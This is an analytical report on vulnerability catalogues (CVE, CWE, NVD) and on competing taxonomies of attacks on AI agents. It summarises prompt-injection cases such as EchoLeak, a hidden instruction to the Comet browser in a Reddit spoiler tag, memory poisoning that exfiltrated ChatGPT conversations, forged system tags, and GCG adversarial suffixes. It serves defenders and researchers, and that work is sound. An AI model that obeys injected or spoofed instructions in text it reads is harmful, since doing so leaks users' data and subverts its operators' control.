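### Twice as many flaws and fewer checks

A CVE record by itself contains little detail. Since 2005, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has added information such as a severity score, a list of affected products and a CWE label. Many security tools rely on these additions, but NIST has fallen behind in adding them since early 2024.

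NIST (2026) reports that the number of new CVE records rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every record. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists the three groups that now get priority: flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software it has designated as critical. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled".

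NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one. This avoids duplicate work, but it removes a check on vendors. Readers could see from EchoLeak's two different scores that its severity was open to dispute. For a similar flaw today, they would probably see only the vendor's score.

The number of new CVE records more than doubled in 2026. Forecasts for the year that Infosecurity Magazine collected in April ranged from about 50,000 to about 70,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by November 13, against about 48,000 in all of 2025. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, so even simple counts differ somewhat between trackers. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

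More CVE numbers don't necessarily mean more danger. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady share of the flaws, about 1.4%. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), the analyst Jerry Gamblin argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem and that a longer list of names is not a catastrophe. That is a fair defense of the list, but the work behind each name has also grown. Participants complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and long AI-written submissions. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described flaws in abandoned projects where nobody could say who should assign the number.

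#### The funding scare

CISA is the CVE program's only sponsor. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the program's board that its contract to run CVE would expire the next day. At the last moment, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. By then some board members had announced a nonprofit foundation to take over the program, and people in Europe were promoting numbering schemes that did not depend on the US government.

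A year later Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages CISA's work on the program, told a conference that funding was secure and had "never been an issue", according to Infosecurity Magazine. CISA said in 2025 that the problem was the administration of the contract, not a lack of money. The cause would have mattered little to users if the program had stopped assigning numbers.

#### How reliable the root-cause labels are

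The case for CWE assumes that people can identify a root cause and label it correctly. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (August 2026), Nong, Du and colleagues published the first large test of this assumption. They took 15,556 flaws in open-source software from 2017 to 2026, all with a public fix, so that they could compare each label with the code.

They built an AI system with two parts. One part reads the description, the advisory, the code and the repair, and chooses the weakness that best fits. It works from MITRE's definitions and has no training on NVD's labels, which would have taught it the mistakes it was meant to find. The other part compares NVD's label with the evidence and decides whether the label is exact, defensible or wrong. These were the results:

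| Verdict on NVD's label | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 49.70% |
| Defensible because CWE entries overlap | 25.01% |
| Defensible alternative | 6.36% |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 3.63% |

The remaining 15% or so fell outside these four verdicts. The first figure makes NVD's labels look less accurate than they are. On a test set of 100 flaws with carefully checked labels, the system picked exactly the right weakness only 85 times, so even perfect NVD labels would have differed from its choices in about 15% of cases.

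The last figure is better supported, because people reviewed all 564 flaws behind it. They confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of the sample. The true rate could be higher, since the reviewers didn't see errors that the system missed.

An error rate of about 3% is tolerable for many purposes. Imprecise labels are a bigger problem for anyone who counts weaknesses or trains a tool on the data, because more than 16% of the labels were entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits. The overlap figure also fits poorly with CWE 5.0, since MITRE describes overlapping entries as uncommon. Nong and colleagues count more kinds of ambiguity than MITRE's new marker covers, but if a quarter of labels have a plausible alternative, MITRE will have many pairs to mark.

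One of the errors concerns CVE-2026-26014, a flaw in encryption software. The encryption method needs a new number, called a nonce, for every message. The software picked nonces at random, so one could repeat, and an attacker could then recover a secret key and forge messages. The root cause is nonce reuse, CWE-323, but NVD labeled the flaw CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, which is a consequence of the reuse. CWE, unlike OWASP's list, is meant to name only causes, but even experienced labelers sometimes choose a label that describes the consequence.

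Simple corrections would not help much, because the 434 errors involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and nearly all the pairs occurred only once. Critical flaws had no better labels than moderate ones. The best predictor of a good label was the organization that assigned the CVE number. The share of labels that contradicted the evidence rose from roughly 1–3% in 2017 and 2018 to 3–6% since 2021, and the sample mostly predates the surge of 2026. *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September CISA published a framework for better CVE data that defines four dimensions of quality.

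### Lessons for catalogs of attacks on agents

CVE went from a proposal to a public list in eight months, while CWE, the classification of weaknesses, took until 2006. Makers of agent catalogs who can't agree on categories could also start by numbering the cases. The numbers should keep their meaning, unlike OWASP's codes, whose meanings change between editions. MITRE published two versions of CWE on the same day to spare its users an inconvenience less serious than codes changing meaning.

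The trouble with default passwords suggests writing the counting rules before reports arrive. An attacker can phrase the same injected instruction in endless ways, so a catalog that gave each wording its own number would soon be useless. A single number for all prompt injection would not help an administrator either. A reasonable first attempt is to give one number to all the attacks that a single change to the product would stop.

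CWE's two main views show that one list can serve both researchers and programmers if each entry can appear in several places. With similar views, Iyer and colleagues could have filed a malicious web page under both hijacking and theft, instead of having to choose one cell.

Delegation let CVE grow to a size that MITRE could not have managed alone, but the audit found that label quality varies more between CNAs than between years, languages or severity levels. An agent catalog that accepts labels from vendors should therefore record who assigned each one and recheck a sample. It should also avoid depending on one organization, because the contract scare of April 2025 threatened CVE numbering, and NIST's cutback in analysis a year later left many CVEs without an independent assessment.

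The analogy with CVE is limited because OWASP's risks, ATLAS's techniques and NIST's attack classes are different kinds of things, so a common number can't make them equivalent. In 1999 the scanners, databases and advisories all described the same kind of thing, and CVE only had to show which descriptions matched. A common number can still identify a case like EchoLeak, and each catalog can then attach its own label to it.

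Some cases involve no vulnerability that CVE could number. Baker and colleagues limited the list to vulnerabilities in computer systems and left out attackers and their tools. SesameOp needed no flaw in the AI service it used, and the Replit incident had no attacker. People also disagree about whether a model's tendency to obey injected text counts as a product flaw.

Repairs are also harder to observe. A patch to ordinary software changes particular lines of code, which Nong and colleagues could read to check a root cause. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, where outsiders can't see the code from before or after the repair. When an agent runs as a hosted service, the vendor may be the only party able to say what the root cause was, and outsiders couldn't repeat the audit to check its answer.

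## Whether one classification can serve everyone

A shared number for EchoLeak would let every catalog keep its own label for the attack. People who build and use catalogs disagree about whether that is enough. Some think different labels are useful because developers, detection teams and auditors need different things. Others think the different labels prevent people from comparing catalogs, and want a shared scheme or at least shared names.

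An online guide, *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, presents the catalogs as complementary. OWASP's lists cover what can go wrong, ATLAS covers how adversaries attack, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organization should manage the risks. OWASP has three Top 10s for AI, including one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The guide attributes their overlaps to the same flaw taking different forms in a chatbot, an agent and a protocol. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025), a review of 198 papers, also sorts threats by the kind of system they apply to. It distinguishes six uses of a language model, including chatbots, agents and fine-tuning, so a company that never trains a model can skip the threats that arise only in training.

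Damianakis and Psounis, by contrast, describe the field's vocabulary as fragmented. If one company reports its security tests by delivery route and another by the attacker's goal, a buyer can't tell from the reports which product resisted more attacks. A researcher who wants to combine results from many papers has the same problem.

### Forty-four schemes side by side

The largest comparison so far comes from the work on PIAtlas, a taxonomy whose six classes describe how an attacker constructs the text. Damianakis and Psounis looked for every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaking that appeared between 2022 and September 2026. They took the 1,488 categories in 44 of these schemes and tried to place each one in PIAtlas. They could place 779. The other 709 sort attacks by something else, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery channel, the stage of the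 attack or the method of searching for a text that works.

No two schemes divide attack construction the same way. HackAPrompt, a 2023 prompt-hacking competition, produced a list of 29 techniques, while the benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection has five types of attack. In a 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues put most handwritten attacks under the single heading "manual template".

Individual categories also match poorly. NIST's "word transformation" covers Pig Latin, synonyms and splitting a request into pieces, which are three separate techniques in PIAtlas. The "Persuasion" column in the matrix by Iyer and colleagues covers two PIAtlas classes, social engineering and scenario framing. Three other columns in the matrix match no PIAtlas class because they describe the route the text takes, its medium or access to the model's inner workings. Both teams worked from an explicit model of an attack,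 but neither could convert its counts into the other's categories.

The two halves of the comparison support different sides of the dispute. The 709 categories that sort by something other than how attackers write the text are weak evidence of a defect, since a list of goals and a list of disguises can both be correct and useful. The other 779 all describe how attackers write the text, so the differences among them are harder to defend.

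The exact split is uncertain. Damianakis and Psounis made the placements themselves to support their argument that the field needed a new taxonomy, and many categories mix construction with something else. NIST's "injection hiding", for example, includes both encoded text (construction) and text that a reader can't see on the page (delivery). Damianakis and Psounis have published every placement, so readers can redo the count.

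#### A disguise that few schemes name

An attacker can make text look like it came from a trusted source, for example by putting a fake "system" tag around an instruction or by imitating the result of a tool. PIAtlas calls this structural spoofing. Of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compare in most detail, only eight have a category for it. ATLAS is one of them because it includes a technique for planting a forged document inside an entry that a system retrieves. NIST has no such category. OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection mentions structural spoofing only in its advice on defenses.

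The comparison suggests a few reasons for the gap. NIST and OWASP sort injections mainly by goal or route, which doesn't separate them by where the text appears to come from. Many of the other schemes cover jailbreaks that a user types into a model on its own, with no tool results or retrieved documents to imitate. Some schemes also group faking the source of text with ordinary lying. In the benchmark CyberSecEval, for example, "system mode" covers both an attacker who claims to be an insider and one who forges system tags.

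Merging forged tags with false claims of authority hides the fact that they need different defenses. A developer can counter forged tags by marking outside text in a way that an attacker can't copy. This doesn't stop an attacker who politely pretends to be the boss, which calls for checking the sender's authority outside the conversation. Damianakis and Psounis found forged structure in about three-quarters of a sample of attack texts from a competition in which people tried to beat live defenses. A shared scheme could easily add this distinction, which would help both developers and detection teams.

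### One method under 29 names

Inconsistent names cause confusion even when researchers agree on categories. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023, searches for a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes a model more likely to comply when an attacker adds it to a forbidden request. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for GCG in 376 papers, and 11 names for another method, AutoDAN, in 259 papers.

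Such duplicates make the number of known attacks look larger than it is. To remove them, the team had to build more than 50 groups of variant names by hand, with rules to prevent false matches. One rule kept GCG from being merged with "gradient-based", because GCG is only one of many gradient-based methods. Another kept GCG separate from "adversarial suffix", the string it produces. The team also checked papers' claims of novelty against the rest of the collection and corrected 33 false ones.

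The figure of 29 may overstate the problem, because it counts every distinct written form and a specialist will recognize many of these as variants of a familiar name. Newcomers and software that counts attacks won't recognize them.

Iyer and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem, with 60 of the 507 most specific categories in their taxonomy each holding ten or more distinct techniques. The category for altered images holds 126. They recommend splitting the largest categories, but somebody still has to decide when a variant should get its own name, much as CVE's first board had to decide how many entries to make for default passwords.

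Researchers disagree about how the field's two basic terms, "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", relate. Moia and colleagues note that people often use them interchangeably. ATLAS lists them as separate techniques, OWASP treats jailbreaking as prompt injection aimed at the model's safety rules, and Damianakis and Psounis say that the two overlap. The choice of definition has a large effect on counts. Iyer and colleagues report 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking and 472 of prompt injection, which in their taxonomy means injection through outside material. Under OWASP's definition, nearly all 3,341 could count as prompt injection. Whether researchers seem to have neglected prompt injection could therefore depend on the definition used.

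Shared names for attack methods are probably the easiest improvement to make, because people can agree that two papers describe the same method without agreeing on how to classify it.

### ATLAS cases under OWASP headings

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, tested how well two of the main catalogs fit together. They read 52 ATLAS case studies and coded them using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications as a fixed set of categories. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap:

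- Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in the ATLAS cases.
- Some vulnerabilities are specific to one modality, meaning a type of data such as text, images or audio.
- Adversaries prepare for attacks in ways that OWASP's categories don't capture.

These gaps probably have different causes. A category such as "Misinformation" often involves no attacker, so a catalog of adversaries is unlikely to contain many examples, and merging the two catalogs wouldn't add any. The gap in coverage of attack preparation reflects the readers that each catalog serves. A detection team would want to know that an attacker may train a stand-in for the target model and practice on it, but the target's developer can do little to stop this, so OWASP has good reason to leave it out.

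The gap in modality is the one a shared scheme seems most likely to close. A common list could record which types of data each attack works on, and both groups of readers could use that. However, the study compares OWASP's categories with ATLAS's case studies, and ATLAS also has techniques that no case study illustrates, so the catalog may cover what the cases leave out.

### Crosswalks and what they lose

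A crosswalk is less ambitious than a shared scheme, because every catalog keeps its own categories. The 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list had links to other frameworks under each entry. In the 2026 edition, OWASP replaced them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti lists them:

- from MITRE: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- from NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion for generative AI
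- from OWASP: the Agentic Top 10, a guide to data security and a system for scoring vulnerabilities
- from the Cloud Security Alliance: a set of recommended controls, or protective measures

SC Media describes the nine documents as external, but three of them come from OWASP. They also differ in kind. Matching a risk to a CWE entry suggests a cause, while matching it to a control suggests a remedy. An auditor may want both, but neither kind of match shows that two catalogs mean the same thing.

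OWASP tied each mapping to a particular version of the other framework, so a reader can always look up what the mapping meant. But the appendix goes out of date as those frameworks change. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a mapping from August was probably several releases behind by December.

In September, OWASP published a larger table, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and ISO standards. Checking every vulnerability against every framework takes 1,275 comparisons, and a new edition of any framework requires repeating 51 of them.

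#### One row in detail

A personal project called Gurple shows what a single row can look like. Its page *Prompt Injection* matches that attack to entries in ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE. The last column here compares the definitions:

| Entry matched to prompt injection | What it covers | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | The same attack | Nearly equal |
| ATLAS AML.TA0005, Execution | Any way of running an attacker's code or commands through AI | Broader |
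| ATT&CK TA0002, Execution | Running an attacker's code on ordinary systems | Overlapping |
| CWE-77 | Outside input that changes a command | Overlapping |
| CWE-94 and CWE-95 | Outside input that a program runs as code | Possible consequence |
| CWE-116 | Output that a program fails to encode safely | Possible later step |
| CWE-1426 | AI output that a program fails to check | Possible later step |
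| CWE-1427 | Outside input that a program puts into a prompt without making it safe | Closest match in CWE |

The row lists six weaknesses for one attack, prompt injection. This helps a developer who looks up the attack see that several different mistakes may be involved. But the row gives all six the same status, even though four concern output or code, where things go wrong after the model has obeyed the attacker.

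The row works even worse in reverse. Most programs that run outside input as code have no language model, so a flaw labeled CWE-94 is usually not a prompt injection. The row includes CWE-77 but not CWE-74, so a simple search based on it would have found EchoLeak before Microsoft corrected the flaw's label and missed it afterwards. A search that accounts for CWE-77 being a special case of CWE-74 could avoid this mistake.

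A crosswalk would lose less meaning if its makers recorded how each pair of entries is related, as Mann and Christey proposed for CVE in 1999. They also warned that if one entry overlaps a second, and the second overlaps a third, the first and third may not overlap. A team that maps OWASP to CWE through ATLAS therefore needs to check the resulting matches.

### Cisco's unified framework

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that existing catalogs each cover only part of the problem, and they offer a single scheme for all of it. The first version lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. It covers attacks on training data, running systems, agents and the supply chain, and the team wants developers, security staff and managers to use it as a shared vocabulary.

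Their best argument is that a single attack can fall under more than one list. In their example, someone uses prompt injection to get past a content filter and steals training data at the same time. A company with separate teams for harmful content and security might record this as two unrelated events. A common scheme would make it easier to recognize them as one attack.

The comparison with rivals is less persuasive. Chang and colleagues rated ATLAS, NIST, OWASP, the guidance of AI companies and their own Cisco framework on seven dimensions. They gave Cisco's framework a "Yes" on all seven. Of the 28 ratings they gave the other four, three were "Yes", 17 were "Partial" and eight were "No".

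Cisco has an interest in the result because it sells security products and hopes its customers will use the framework. This shows most clearly in the choice of dimensions. Several, such as lifecycle scope and multiple types of data, are also design principles of Cisco's framework. Another is "Unified integration", which a unified framework has by definition. The comparison has no row for records of real attacks, where ATLAS would do well, or for ranking by priority, where OWASP would do well.

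At least one rating also looks wrong. Cisco's report gives ATLAS a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, but MITRE had already added the agent techniques from its work with Zenity and one for self-replicating prompts. "Partial" would have been fairer. Some of the low marks are reasonable, since ATLAS isn't a catalog of harmful content and NIST says its taxonomy is not exhaustive.

Academics with nothing to sell make similar tables. Moia and colleagues compare their review with more than 20 earlier surveys, and theirs has a mark in nearly every column. In the comparison by Damianakis and Psounis, PIAtlas likewise covers all six of its own classes. People naturally compare other work with their own on the points their own was meant to improve. Such a table is useful for learning what its makers were trying to do, but it doesn't measure the alternatives well.

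Cisco's scheme also has the same problem with overlaps as the older catalogs. It assigns each technique to one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several. Direct prompt injection, for example, is AITech-1.1, under "Goal Hijacking", and would presumably keep that number even when the attacker's aim is to steal data. Unless other publishers give up their own lists, a unified framework also adds another list to map. Mapping six catalogs to each other involves 15 pairs, and adding a seventh raises that to 21.

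### Which differences a shared scheme could remove

Catalogs differ for several reasons, and only some of them would disappear if everyone adopted the same scheme:

| Cause | Example | Could a shared scheme remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names | GCG has 29 of them | Yes |
| Classification axis | NIST sorts by objective, PIAtlas by construction | Mostly, by recording several axes |
| Release date | ATLAS changes monthly, OWASP's LLM list every year or two | Only with a common schedule |
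| Unit | CVE counts flaws, ATLAS counts techniques | No, but it could link them |
| Audience | Developers and detection teams need different details | No, but they could share data |
| Sponsor | Companies promote the risks and schemes they know best | No |
| Admission rule | OWASP accepts a vote, ATLAS wants a working attack | Only if publishers agree on evidence |

The axis is the most promising of these, because people don't have to choose just one. OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection already describes an attack by three separate features: where the text comes in, how the attack spreads and how the attacker encodes the text. A shared record could extend this approach. EchoLeak's might look like this:

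| Field | Value for EchoLeak | Source of the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Retrieved content | OWASP |
| Encoding | Plain text | OWASP |
| Construction | Instruction manipulation, social engineering | PIAtlas |
| Objective | Breach of privacy | NIST |
| Weakness | CWE-74 | CWE |

Real incidents give a good reason to keep several fields. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks and found that in many the clever part was the delivery. In one, the attacker hid a plain instruction to Perplexity's Comet browser behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. PIAtlas labels this attack "instruction manipulation", a label that fits nearly every injection. The spoiler tag would appear only in a field for delivery.

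More fields also mean more work and more chances to disagree. When two experts sorted attacks for Iyer and colleagues, they chose the same cell only 86% of the time, even though they had just two axes and a suggested answer. A shared record should probably start with the few fields that people can fill in consistently and leave the rest optional.

The audiences would still differ, but that doesn't require separate data. CWE already gives researchers and programmers different views of the same entries, and OWASP offers the same 2026 list to developers, architects, security teams and executives. These groups can't easily share an order of priority, though, because a developer's first concern may be a permission that nobody needs, while a detection team's may be an attack that leaves few traces.

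A shared scheme could make the influence of sponsors worse. A company that overrates one risk now affects only one list, and readers can compare that list with others. If there were only one list, the same bias would affect everyone who used it. This is a reason to put a neutral body in charge of the shared scheme and to let other catalogs continue, even if they all use the same names and case numbers.

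The admission rule is the hardest difference to settle by design. A combined catalog that accepted anything practitioners worry about would contain risks that nobody has demonstrated. One that required three independent sources for each new class, as PIAtlas does, would leave out attacks that ATLAS already lists. A combined catalog could accept all of these and state the evidence for each, as MITRE does with its maturity levels, but its publishers would still need to agree on what counts as evidence.

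## What evidence a new attack class needs

A catalog can admit an attack when experts fear it, when researchers have made it work, or when it has harmed someone. OWASP's votes can admit an attack that experts only fear, while ATLAS requires at least a laboratory result and labels each technique with the strength of its evidence. None of the six main catalogs requires evidence of harm. The closest to such a requirement is in CISA's separate list of ordinary software flaws, which includes a flaw only after attackers have exploited it.

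If a catalog admits an attack class too early, later work can keep using the category after the catalog drops it. In 2023, when ChatGPT's plugins were a few months old, OWASP included "Insecure Plugin Design" in its top-ten list. It dropped the heading in the next edition, but Chu's 2026 survey still used it. In a list limited to ten, a speculative entry also takes a place from a better-established one.

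If a catalog adds an attack too late, developers have no entry to test against, and evidence for the class is harder to collect because people file each case under an existing heading. Respan reports that OWASP noticed this with the attacks it added to existing entries in 2026, whose incidents "were real before they had anywhere to sit". A catalog that waits for many cases may therefore wait a long time.

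How much evidence a new attack class needs depends on the catalog. ATLAS can add a doubtful technique with little harm because it has no limit on length and can mark the technique as feasible. A mistaken entry does more harm in CWE because other databases store CWE numbers permanently.

### Prompt injection from 2022 to 2024

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a September 2022 blog post, after Riley Goodside had demonstrated the attack on Twitter. Within days, Twitter users were hijacking a bot belonging to Remoteli, a remote-jobs site, by sending it instructions in their posts. The bot is the only 2022 case in the registry by Kumar and colleagues, who note that it chose and published text without human approval.

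| Date | Event | Months after naming |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Willison names the attack | 0 |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe indirect injection | 5 |
| March 2023 | First suggestion to CWE | 6 |
| April 2023 | A CVE record, CVE-2023-29374, describes prompt injection in the LangChain framework | 7 |
| August 2023 | OWASP puts prompt injection first on its LLM list; second suggestion to CWE | 11 |
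| October 2023 | MITRE adds it to ATLAS | 13 |
| January 2024 | NIST includes it in AI 100-2 | 16 |
| June 2024 | Full submission to CWE | 21 |
| November 2024 | MITRE publishes CWE-1427 in CWE 4.16 | 26 |

Direct injection had met all three standards within about a week, although the harm to Remoteli was mostly embarrassment. The catalogs took between 11 and 26 months to give it a heading, so a lack of evidence explains little of the delay. OWASP didn't start its list for LLMs until 2023. CVE could record a case early because it needed only a flaw in a named product, not agreement on a new class.

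CWE took the longest. MITRE published CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, 20 months after the first suggestion. Two outside contributors suggested prompt injection, one on March 27, 2023, and the other on August 22, and MITRE eventually used parts of both suggestions. The next step in the record came about 15 months after the first suggestion, when Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made a submission on June 21, 2024. CWE's working group on AI then gave feedback over several meetings, and MITRE published the entry about five months after the submission.

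MITRE had a harder job than OWASP because a CWE entry has to name a developer's mistake. The entry defines the mistake as building a prompt from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell user input from the developer's directions. Even this definition doesn't clearly cover indirect injection. MITRE advises labelers that a different weakness may be the root cause if the developer used a third-party source that should not have been trusted. MITRE has edited the entry four times since publication and still lists its status as "Incomplete". Since the extra year did not produce a finished definition, MITRE probably should have published a rough entry in 2023 and marked it as provisional.

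### Poisoned memory

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document or web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which keeps notes between conversations. That September, Rehberger used a planted memory to make the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's later conversations to an outside server.

OWASP included memory poisoning in its guide to agent threats in February 2025, nine months after the first of these demonstrations. MITRE added it to ATLAS that September, and OWASP gave it a heading in the Top 10 for agents in December. MITRE took 16 months to list an attack already demonstrated on a popular product, slightly longer than for prompt injection.

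Memory poisoning may not be a class of its own. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications puts it under prompt injection, as an aggravating factor that lets one injection survive into later sessions. OWASP's other list includes it as a separate risk.

A demonstration shows that an attack works, but not that it needs its own heading. One reasonable test is whether defenders have to do something different. Closing the conversation usually ends an ordinary injection, whereas a false memory stays until someone finds and deletes it. This seems a good enough reason for a separate heading, at least in a catalog for people who build or monitor agents. Kumar and colleagues apply OWASP's heading to a case only if there is evidence that the corrupted information affected what the agent did later, so a planted note that the agent never used would not qualify.

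### Where OWASP's voters and records disagreed

OWASP's 2026 edition allows a comparison between what experts fear and what public databases contain, because the project ranked the same risks by both. The results for four of the risks were:

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Public records | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Close to the records | Close to the vote | 2 |
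| Excessive Agency | Close to the records | Close to the vote | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

Respan names Sensitive Information Disclosure as the risk with the closest agreement, while Michael Bargury of Zenity names Excessive Agency in an OWASP announcement (2026). The two large disagreements are better documented and matter more for deciding what evidence to accept. If OWASP had selected risks only by the number of records, its 2026 list would not have included prompt injection.

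#### The defense effect

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". By this account, the count is low because companies spend money and effort on defense, and the risk would return if they stopped.

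This is plausible, since successful defenses rarely make news. But it seems to conflict with the project's other advice. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now considered unavoidable, and that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, many injections should be succeeding. Both claims could be true if companies often fail to stop the injection but limit what the model can do afterwards, so there is no harm to report.

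That would explain a shortage of harmful incidents better than a shortage of records. Much of OWASP's data came from vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. A bank's excellent defenses don't reduce the number of flaws researchers find in a small company's chatbot. Attention to a risk can even increase the count, because more people look for it.

The explanation also needs a reason why prompt injection is special. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet the vote and the records matched for those leaks. The argument is also hard to disprove unless someone measures the defenses separately. Invicti, for example, concludes that low incident counts mean the defenses are working, but a high count would also have justified keeping prompt injection first.

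#### Injections filed under their consequences

Alternatively, the databases may contain many injections under other names. Someone sorting by CVE title would file EchoLeak under Sensitive Information Disclosure, because only the description mentions an injection.

An attack that fits OWASP's own definition of prompt injection may also be reported as something else. NTT Data Intellilink (2026), a Japanese IT company, quotes an example from the 2026 entry on prompt injection in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or issue tracker. A user's model reads the text and then copies private code or the contents of a database, using permissions that the attacker doesn't have. The victim will notice the leak long before anyone finds the ticket, so a short incident report may describe a leak, or an agent with too many permissions, and leave out the injection.

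Even a clearly described flaw can fit two headings. CVE-2026-126767, a record from November 2026, concerns REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant could be manipulated into revealing its hidden instructions. CWE classifies the flaw by its cause, as CWE-1427. OWASP's list has one heading for the cause, Prompt Injection, and another for the result, Hidden Context Exposure. If a classifier must assign each record a single heading, its makers' rule for choosing between cause and result can change the headings of many records.

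CWE labels wouldn't have solved this for OWASP. CWE-1427 didn't exist before November 2024, and many later injections, including EchoLeak, don't have it. Labelers also interpret its scope differently. CVE-2026-123653 concerns a coding tool that followed instructions in a project's files, which is indirect injection. Under CWE's guidance, a different weakness might be appropriate for indirect injection, but the labeler used CWE-1427 and added a second label for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Using two labels is probably best in this case because together they record both parts of the mistake.

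#### The choice of databases

The sources of the records may also favor some risks. A chatbot that gives false legal advice can cause harm without having a vulnerability, so most cases of misinformation presumably came from OWASP's database of AI harms. Records of flaws that researchers report to vendors are more likely to come from the vulnerability databases.

An invented example shows how much the mix of databases could matter. Suppose 12% of records in the vulnerability databases concern prompt injection and 1% concern misinformation, while in the harm database 2% concern prompt injection and 30% concern misinformation.

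| Records collected (invented) | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 vulnerabilities and 500 harms | 610 | 200 |
| 500 vulnerabilities and 5,000 harms | 160 | 1,505 |

The order reverses even though the risks have not changed. OWASP's real proportions may be less extreme, but they affect any ranking by raw counts to some degree.

The definition of an incident has a similar effect. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a dataset that one developer shares through the Python Package Index (PyPI), includes real breaches, published vulnerabilities, research attacks and detailed red-team findings. It also has one entry for each test in the vulnerability scanner garak and one for each plug-in or strategy in another testing tool. If garak's developers write ten more injection tests, the dataset could gain ten entries without anyone being attacked. The total is therefore a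 poor measure of harm unless users filter the entries with a separate field, which records whether each one is a real event or research.

#### Failures without an attacker

A simpler possible explanation for the high misinformation count is that the records include many cases in which the model was just wrong and something downstream relied on its output. The security company Mend.io makes this argument, adding that practitioners think mainly about attackers. Advait Patel similarly told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what people worry about, while the data shows what has caused harm.

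This is consistent with who votes, since a security specialist may regard a wrong answer as a quality problem for somebody else to fix. Invicti adds that teams may be judging misinformation by how they used models in the past, when a person read the answer. If an agent acts on the answer, a mistake can directly cause a deleted file or an unnecessary repair.

Mend.io says the records show that failures without an attacker are the most expensive. OWASP's record ranking is based on the number of cases, which can't establish this because a hundred wrong answers from a chatbot may cost less than one stolen customer database.

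#### Data that could decide

These explanations are compatible, and several may be partly right. Each one predicts something different, though, so better data could show how much each contributes:

| Explanation | What we would expect if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defenses | Many blocked attempts, and more successful injections where defenses are weak | Logs of attempts and results from companies with different defenses |
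| Filing by consequence | Many records of leaks and excessive agency begin with an injection | A sample of OWASP's records relabeled for cause and consequence separately |
| Choice of databases | The order changes from one database to another | OWASP's ranking recalculated for each source |
| Voters focus on attackers | Security staff rank misinformation lower than people who handle customer complaints or product failures | The same vote held among other professions |

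OWASP could relabel a few hundred records and recalculate the ranking with data it already has. A proper test of the defense effect would require companies to share their logs, and a log of blocked attempts would still miss injections that nobody detected.

Filing by consequence currently has the most direct support, because known cases such as EchoLeak show how it happens, although nobody has measured how large the effect is. The mix of databases very likely affects misinformation. The defense effect has the least evidence, but prompt injection can still rank first without it, since researchers have demonstrated the attack against many products and no reliable fix exists.

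### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, from September 2026, avoids some of the problems in OWASP's data by recording what happened in each event separately from how it became public. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needed a working link and a direct quotation as evidence. They excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they couldn't retrieve any supporting evidence.

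A case counts as realized harm only if a real person or organization suffered a consequence. Everything else is a demonstrated capability, even if the researcher attacked a live product. EchoLeak is a demonstrated capability because nobody documented any harm to a customer, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their title. That description is fair because Copilot was a real product in daily use, but it would be misleading in a count of companies that had lost data.

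The route to publication turns out to predict the outcome almost completely:

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

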